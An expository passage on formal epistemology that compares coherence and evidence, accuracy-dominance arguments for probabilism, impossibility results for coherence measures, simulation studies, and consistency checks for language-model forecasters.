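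Alex Worsnip argues in *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence* (2018) that a person's evidence can support beliefs that are incoherent together. Suppose a mechanic's readings support the claim that a pump is failing, but an expert wrongly tells her that they don't, and she has good reason to trust the expert. Her evidence may then support both "the pump is failing" and "my evidence does not support the claim that the pump is failing", although it would be incoherent to believe both. If so, coherence must be a separate requirement from following the evidence. Kolodny's side can reply that the expert's word also weakens the support for the claim about the pump, so the evidence never supports both beliefs.

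The view that incoherence is only a symptom also faces a difficulty when the evidence permits more than one credence. Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 0.3 to 0.7 in "open", and the same range in "closed". If an agent has 0.7 in each, both credences are permitted, yet the pair is incoherent. One could reply that evidence permits whole sets of credences instead of single ones. That seems reasonable, but it builds coherence into the standard for responding to evidence. The two sides then agree about which agents are at fault and disagree only about why.

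### Accuracy dominance

In 1998, James Joyce defended probabilism on grounds of accuracy alone. He argued that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance.

The table shows the total squared error of several pairs of credences in "open" and "closed". This is twice the Brier score, which averages the two squared errors. The last column gives the squared distance from each pair to the nearest coherent pair.

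| Credences | Error if open | Error if closed | Squared distance to coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.005 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0 |

The contradictory agent's error is 0.82 in either case, because one credence misses the truth by 0.1 and the other by 0.9. Moving both credences to 0.5 reduces the error to 0.50 in either case, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about the valve to see that the change would make it more accurate.

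Geometry explains the improvement. If we plot the credence in "open" against the credence in "closed", the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The first end is perfectly accurate if the valve is open, and the second if it is closed. The shortest path from (0.9, 0.9) to this line meets it at a right angle at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.9, 0.9) to either end is therefore 0.32 (the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5)) plus 0.50 (the squared distance from there to the end), which is 0.82.

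As Konek notes in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, de Finetti had already proved that an agent's credences avoid a sure loss exactly when no other credences have a better Brier score in every possible case. De Finetti thought of the score as a practical penalty, whereas Joyce treats inaccuracy as a defect in itself. Later proofs extend the result to every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up the errors of separate credences.

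The accuracy argument for coherence depends on the restriction to strictly proper scores. If we measure error by absolute differences instead of squares, the contradictory agent's total is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the same as the undecided agent's 0.5 + 0.5. No pair of credences can do better than 1 in both cases, so the argument against the contradictory agent fails. Defenders of the argument reject absolute error, with good reason, because it rewards exaggeration. An agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition expects an absolute error of 0.48 if it reports 0.6 and only 0.40 if it reports 1.

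Dominance also doesn't determine which credences the agent should adopt. Any coherent pair with a credence in "open" between about 0.36 and 0.64 beats the contradictory agent in both cases. If the agent has strong evidence that the valve is open, it should instead adopt something like (0.9, 0.1), even though that pair would do much worse if the valve were closed.

### Whether less incoherence is better

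No person can fully satisfy probabilism. One axiom requires credence 1 in every tautology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions extend this to all logical truths or even all necessary truths. Even the weakest version includes tautologies too long for anyone to check. Since everyone fails the standard, probabilism needs a way to distinguish small failures from serious ones. Zynda compares this to machining a cylindrical part. No part is perfectly cylindrical, but closer approximations fit better in the machine, so the specification is still useful.

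This comparison only works if becoming more coherent brings some benefit before the agent reaches perfect coherence. De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that if an agent moves its credences part of the way along the straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, its incoherence falls and its accuracy improves whatever the facts are. In the table, moving from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.7, 0.7) reduces the error from 0.82 to 0.58 in both cases. The proof requires the accuracy measure to be convex and strictly proper, and the same measure has to define which coherent credences are nearest.

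The result covers only movement along that line. The pair (0.8, 0.3) is much less incoherent than (0.9, 0.9), but if the valve is closed, its error of 1.13 is greater. So a less incoherent agent can be less accurate, and we can't justify every comparison between incoherent agents by showing that one is sure to be more accurate.

A weaker connection between coherence and accuracy holds for any two agents. The one farther from coherence can guarantee a larger reduction in its total squared error by changing its credences, because the largest reduction an agent can guarantee equals its squared distance to coherence.

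1. Moving to the nearest coherent credences reduces the error by at least the squared distance in every possible case, as the right angle showed for the valve.
2. Suppose we use those nearest coherent credences as probabilities to calculate an average over the possible cases. The average improvement from adopting them is exactly the squared distance. No alternative can have a larger average improvement, because under a strictly proper score each coherent set of credences has the lowest expected error by its own lights.
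3. If no alternative improves by more than the squared distance on average, none can improve by more than that in every case.

The contradictory agent is therefore missing a guaranteed improvement of 0.32, while the agent with 0.8 and 0.3 is missing only 0.005. To conclude that the second agent is more rational, we also need the principle that missing a larger guaranteed improvement is worse. Many people would accept this principle about money, since turning down a guaranteed £90 seems a worse decision than turning down a guaranteed £1. But it doesn't follow from the original accuracy argument, which concludes only that missing any guaranteed improvement is a fault.

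### Sure loss and good decisions

Staffel also gives a practical reason for approximating coherence, since moving towards the nearest coherent credences reduces the sure loss a bettor can impose. Konek objects that a smaller sure loss doesn't always mean better decisions.

In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but he has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. A bettor can guarantee 0.3 per unit staked against him. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which would reduce the sure loss to 0. Now suppose he has to choose between two options:

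- F pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails.
- G costs him 1 if it lands heads and pays 6 if it lands tails.

Given the true chances, F is worth 3.8 on average and G is worth 4.6. G looks better to anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3. If Joshua consults his credence in heads, he chooses G. If he consults his credence in tails and infers that heads has probability 0.8, he chooses F. Moving both credences to 0.5 makes him immune to Dutch books, but he then chooses F, the worse option, whichever credence he consults.

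He would do better to move towards 0.2 and 0.8. Halfway there, his credences would be 0.2 and 0.5, and halfway to the nearest coherent pair they would be 0.35 and 0.35. The sure loss is 0.15 in both cases, but the expected total squared error is 0.41 for the first pair and 0.545 for the second. Konek also compares credences of 0.2 and 0.794, which are slightly incoherent, with 0.5 and 0.5. Given the true chances, choosing by the incoherent pair has at least as high an expected payoff as choosing by the coherent pair, for any two options whose payoffs depend on the coin.

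Staffel has a partial reply, which Konek acknowledges. She recommends moving towards the nearest coherent credences only as a reasonable default for someone with no other information, and she doesn't offer general advice about how to revise beliefs. Joshua knows the coin's bias, so this default doesn't apply to him. The example still shows that sure loss is a poor measure of practical value.

Konek proposes to measure practical value directly. For each decision, he takes the difference between the best payoff in the actual situation and the payoff of the option the agent should choose given their credence. He then averages this shortfall over possible decisions, weighted by how likely they are or how much the agent cares about them. Each choice between two options has a threshold, like the 1/3 in Joshua's case, at which the agent should switch from one option to the other. If all thresholds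 count equally, the average shortfall is proportional to the squared error, so the Brier score also has a practical interpretation.

Under fairly weak assumptions about the weights, these averages are strictly proper scores, so the dominance argument applies to decisions. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a smaller average shortfall whatever the facts are. This repairs the practical argument for full coherence. To justify partial improvements, Konek needs a single change that is certain to improve both accuracy and practical value, but improving each may require a different change.

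He therefore adds an assumption that the two scores are "sufficiently similar". The Brier score is similar enough to either the logarithmic score or the spherical score, another common strictly proper rule, but the logarithmic and spherical scores are not similar enough to each other. If one of them measures accuracy and the other practical value, no small change to credences of 0.9 and 0.2 is certain to improve both. Konek doesn't fully defend the assumption, and his proof covers only a proposition and its negation. He points out that Staffel's convexity requirement is also controversial.

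### Luck in updating

Babic also objects that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents become too sensitive to luck, because the same way of learning can make an agent more or less coherent depending on what it happens to observe.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 that a valve is open and 0.3 that it is closed, so its credences sum to 1.2. It then reads a gauge and applies Bayes' rule to each credence separately. If the reading is nine times as likely when the valve is open, the credences become about 0.988 and 0.045, and their sum exceeds 1 by only 0.03. If the reading is nine times as likely when the valve is closed, they become about 0.50 and 0.79, and their sum exceeds 1 by 0.29. The agent followed the same rule in both cases, so it seems wrong to call it more rational in one of them.

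The objection depends partly on the measure. On the logit scale, Bayes' rule adds the same amount to one credence that it subtracts from the other, so the violation in the valve example stays at 1.35 whichever reading the agent sees. Luck therefore doesn't affect the violation in that example, but this may not hold with more propositions or other ways of updating.

De Bona and Staffel suggest another solution, judging the agent's plan for updating before the evidence arrives. They reject plans that increase the sure loss an opponent could obtain by betting both before and after the agent learns something. A plan's quality then doesn't depend on which evidence the agent happens to get. This is a convincing answer for plans, but someone who scores only an agent's current credences can still mistake a lucky observation for better reasoning.

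### The witness model

Accuracy arguments concern coherence in de Finetti's sense, whereas coherentists claim that beliefs are more likely to be true if they support one another. The simplest version of this claim fails because adding a belief to a set can never raise the probability that everything in the set is true. In the example of Tweety, adding "penguin" raised Shogenji's measure from 0.04 to 4 without making the whole description any more likely to be correct. Kuan (2015), in *Coherence Preservation*, traces this criticism to work by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield in the 1990s.

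A fairer test is whether coherence matters once someone has reported the propositions. Suppose each of n witnesses reports one proposition. A witness makes the report with probability p if the proposition is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. The witnesses are independent, meaning each report depends only on whether its own proposition is true. Let aᵢ be the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly i of the propositions are false, so a₀ is the probability that all of them are true.

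If i propositions are false, the probability of getting all n reports is pⁿ⁻ⁱqⁱ. Dividing by pⁿ and writing x for q/p gives

P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

If the witnesses are perfectly reliable, x is 0 and the result is 1. If they are useless, x is 1 and the result is a₀, so even highly coherent reports from them add no credibility.

In this model, reports that score higher on a measure of coherence can be less likely to be true. In the earlier robbery example with ten suspects, three witnesses named 1-2-3, 1-2-4 and 1-3-4 in the first set of reports, and 1-2-3, 1-4-5 and 1-6-7 in the second. The first set scored higher on Schupbach's measure because any two of its lists share two names instead of one. But if x is 0.25, the probability that all three reports are true, and so that suspect 1 is guilty, is 0.54 with the first set and 0.70 with the second.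 The probability is lower with the first set because two witnesses named each of suspects 2, 3 and 4, so any of these suspects could be guilty if only one witness were wrong.

### The impossibility results

Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that no measure can avoid such failures altogether. Suppose the three witnesses name either the lists in set A, which are 1-2-3, 1-2-4 and 1-3-4, or those in set B, which are 1-2-3-4-5, 1-2-6-7 and 1-3-8-9. Only suspect 1 appears on all three lists in each set, so a₀ is 0.1 for both. The table gives the probability that all three reports are true. (The lists are invented for illustration.)

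| x, from reliable to unreliable witnesses | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Set B is more likely to be true than set A if the witnesses are reliable. Errors are then rare, so single errors matter most, and if exactly one witness were wrong, two suspects could be guilty in set B, compared with three in set A. If the witnesses are less reliable, double errors matter more, and set A is more likely to be true because six suspects in set B could be guilty if two witnesses were wrong.

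Suppose that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the propositions and not on the witnesses, and that a more coherent set is always at least as likely to be true when a₀ and x are equal. The row for x = 0.1 then rules out A being at least as coherent as B, and the row for x = 0.5 rules out the reverse, so no such ranking can include both sets.

The proof needs sets of more than two propositions. For pairs of propositions with the same a₀, the overlap measure always gives the right order, because moving probability from "one false" to "both false" raises both the overlap and the probability that the reports are true. The proof also assumes that any two sets can be compared. Bovens and Hartmann drop this assumption and accept that a set may be neither more coherent than another, less coherent, nor equally coherent. This is a plausible response to the two sets of lists, but it means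 a single number can't represent coherence, because any two numbers can be compared.

Olsson's related result uses only two witnesses, who make the same report. Each witness is either completely reliable or guessing, and the probability that a guesser makes the report equals the prior probability of its content. Olsson lets this prior vary and fixes the chance that each witness is reliable, whereas Bovens and Hartmann fix the prior.

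Suppose the witnesses agree on a claim with a prior probability of either 0.1 or 0.3. If each witness has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, their agreement raises the probability of the claim to 0.93 with the lower prior and 0.89 with the higher one. If the chance is only 0.2, the order reverses, and the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.59. Agreement on an unlikely claim is harder to explain by guessing, but the claim also has a lower prior, and which effect is stronger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. So no measure that gives the two cases different scores can always give the higher score to the claim that is more likely to be true.

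Olsson's *Against Coherence*, as summarised in Huemer's (2006) review, concludes that high coherence can't ensure a high probability of truth, and that greater coherence doesn't in general make truth more likely, even with other things equal.

### Which assumptions critics reject

Douven and Meijs (2007) emphasise the ambition of these results, which are meant to apply to every definition of coherence. A better formula therefore can't avoid them unless one of the background assumptions is wrong.

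Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, rejects the choice of what to hold equal. He argues that different coherence measures call for different conditions, and that some intuitively plausible conditions avoid the impossibility result. In sets A and B, for example, a₀ is equal but the individual reports aren't equally probable, because the lists have different lengths. Someone who thinks of coherence as a departure from independence might instead fix the individual probabilities and let a₀ vary. For two propositions, a higher a₀ would then raise both Shogenji's measure and the probability that the reports are true.

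This reply shows that the theorem doesn't refute every version of the claim that coherence favours truth. It also weakens the claim, which would then hold only for comparisons that meet the chosen conditions. An agent's actual beliefs usually differ in their individual probabilities, their joint probability and the reliability of their sources all at once.

A similar reply applies to Olsson's assumption that a measure must score some of the cases differently. The overlap measure gives any two identical reports the maximum score, so it never ranks one case wrongly above another. But because it scores all the cases alike, it doesn't help in deciding which agreed claim to believe.

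Coherence might also matter indirectly, as evidence that the sources are reliable. Kuan describes such a proposal by Olsson and Stefan Schubert, based on Shogenji's measure. In Olsson's model, if each witness starts with a 0.5 chance of being reliable, agreement on a claim with prior probability 0.1 raises that chance to 0.85, while agreement on a claim with prior probability 0.3 raises it only to 0.68. Shogenji's measure is also higher for the less probable claim, at 10 compared with 3.3.

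Kuan also reviews proposals that use coherence to rank explanations, or to decide when evidence for one belief also supports the rest. He objects to the measures behind these proposals. Adding a proposition that supports every member of a set should make the set more coherent, but it can lower the set's score on all the mainstream measures.

### Simulated truth-tracking

The impossibility results show that no coherence measure can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal, but a measure could still be right more often than not. *Why Coherence Matters* tests this possibility with random simulations. It introduces a measure that divides a set's overlap by the overlap the set would have if its propositions were independent but had the same individual probabilities.

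Dividing in this way removes the effect of confidence that made plain overlap misleading. The two unrelated pairs from the earlier comparison, at credences of 0.5 and 0.95, both score 1, and the supporting pair scores 2. In an example from the paper, Mr A and Ms B are both likely to attend a party, but she tends to avoid him. In a second version, both are unlikely to attend, but she enjoys his company. Plain overlap gives the reports "A attended" and "B attended" a score of 0.55 in the first version and 0.26 in the second. The new measure gives 0.93 and 4.2, which fits the intuition that the reports belong together better in the second version.

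Each simulation creates a set of possible worlds with random probabilities, picks one as the actual world, and generates between two and seven propositions. A set of propositions counts as true only if every one is true in the actual world. The prior probability that all the propositions are true stays fixed within each comparison, so a measure can't succeed just by favouring probable sets. Each proposition also has a matching piece of true evidence that makes it more probable. Without a condition like this, coherence could, as in a well-constructed fairy tale, be unrelated to truth.

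The researchers then calculated how often each measure would score a true set above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All four overlap measures they tested did better than chance, but their averages were below 0.75. The new measure did best on average, although its lead wasn't statistically significant for sets of two to four propositions. For larger sets, it performed about as well as a much slower measure that averages the overlap between many subsets.

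These results support using coherence as a rough guide when better evidence isn't available. They don't conflict with the impossibility results, because more coherent sets of propositions can be more likely to be true on average even if this fails in some comparisons. The main limitation is that the simulated propositions come with true evidence and random probabilities. An agent's beliefs may instead come from a single unreliable source, or from a process that favours a neat story, and the averages may not apply to them.

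### Rejecting evidence that lowers coherence

People also use coherence to decide which evidence to accept. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* (2025), describe two cases from physics. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists doubted the result because it conflicted with relativity, and a faulty fibre-optic connection turned out to have caused it. But after Robert Millikan used a wrong value for the viscosity of air when he measured the charge of the electron in 1913, later researchers treated more accurate measurements as outliers because they disagreed with his. This delayed the correction.

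Trpin and Justin simulated learners in a small world with four events: it is cloudy, it rains, a sprinkler is on, and the grass is wet. The learners know which events influence which, but must estimate the probabilities from observations. In each of 50 rounds, they receive a batch of observations and calculate new estimates. Ordinary learners always accept the new estimates. Filtering learners find the most probable state of the world before and after the update, and reject the update if that state has become less coherent.

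The table shows how much closer the filtering learners' final estimates were to the true probabilities, measured by the difference in relative entropy. Negative values mean that filtering made the estimates worse. The columns show how far the learners' initial probabilities could be from the true ones.

| Evidence | Up to 0.05 | Up to 0.20 | Up to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% random errors | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
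| 15% random errors | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5% random errors | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% from a biased source | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

Filtering helps most when the evidence is full of random errors and the learner already has good estimates. It then works mainly by keeping those estimates from changing. When the evidence is reliable or the initial estimates are poor, filtering keeps the learner from correcting its mistakes.

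The results for biased evidence are more worrying. Trpin and Justin designed the biased source so that its most probable state was less coherent than in the true world, which should have made its influence easier to detect. In at least some runs, however, filtering learners moved away from the truth while ordinary learners moved towards it, apparently because the filter accepted misleading evidence and rejected good evidence.

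The main comparison doesn't include a learner that rejects the same number of updates at random, so some of the benefit under heavy noise may come from rejecting updates rather than from coherence. A learner with excellent initial estimates would do well in a very noisy world if it ignored most of the evidence for any reason.

### Coherence and accuracy in forecasting models

Forecasting offers a more direct test because predictions can eventually be compared with what happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues look for a way to evaluate forecasts before outcomes are known. Their system generates logically related questions, asks a language model for a probability on each, and checks the answers against one another. The checks cover negation, paraphrase, "and" and "or", consequences, and conditional probabilities. For example, the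 probability that two events both happen should equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first happens.

They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by correcting the forecasts, with payments based on the logarithmic score. Under this score, a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to both an event and its negation, its total penalty is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.4, or about 1.427, whether or not the event happens. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 reduces the penalty to about 1.386, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.041. This profit equals the relative entropy for the same credences in the earlier comparison of distances, just as the guaranteed improvement in squared error equals the squared distance.

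Paleka and colleagues then compared the violations with Brier scores on questions whose answers had become known. Forecasters with smaller violations tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the relationship depended on the consistency check. They also released consistency questions about events that will be settled by 2028, which will allow a longer test. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relationship in stock forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models.

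This relationship is partly mathematical. Incoherent forecasts always carry some avoidable error, so a model with badly contradictory credences can't have the best possible accuracy. But a small violation guarantees only a tiny error. If a model's credences in an event and its negation sum to 1.06, lowering each by 0.03 reduces the total squared error by only 0.0018. Differences in accuracy between nearly coherent models must therefore come mainly from something other than incoherence.

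A likely explanation is that more capable models are better both at tracking logical relations and at using evidence. Coherence would then be a sign of general ability. A tester who knows nothing else about a new model could reasonably use its coherence to predict its accuracy, provided the model resembles those in the original comparison. Suppose 80% of good forecasters and 40% of poor ones pass a coherence test, and half of all forecasters are good. A forecaster that passes then has a 67% chance of being good. If developers trained the poor forecasters to be coherent until 80% of them also passed, that chance would fall back to 50%. In Dragonevskiy's collapsed training runs, such training produced coherent models whose accuracy was no better than chance.

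Even if coherence and accuracy were strongly correlated across models, a model's coherence score wouldn't show which of its beliefs are true. If a forecaster with credence 0.9 that the valve is open and 0.1 that it is closed swapped the two numbers, its coherence score would stay the same, but the swap would make an accurate forecast inaccurate, or the reverse. Choosing between the two forecasts requires evidence about the valve.
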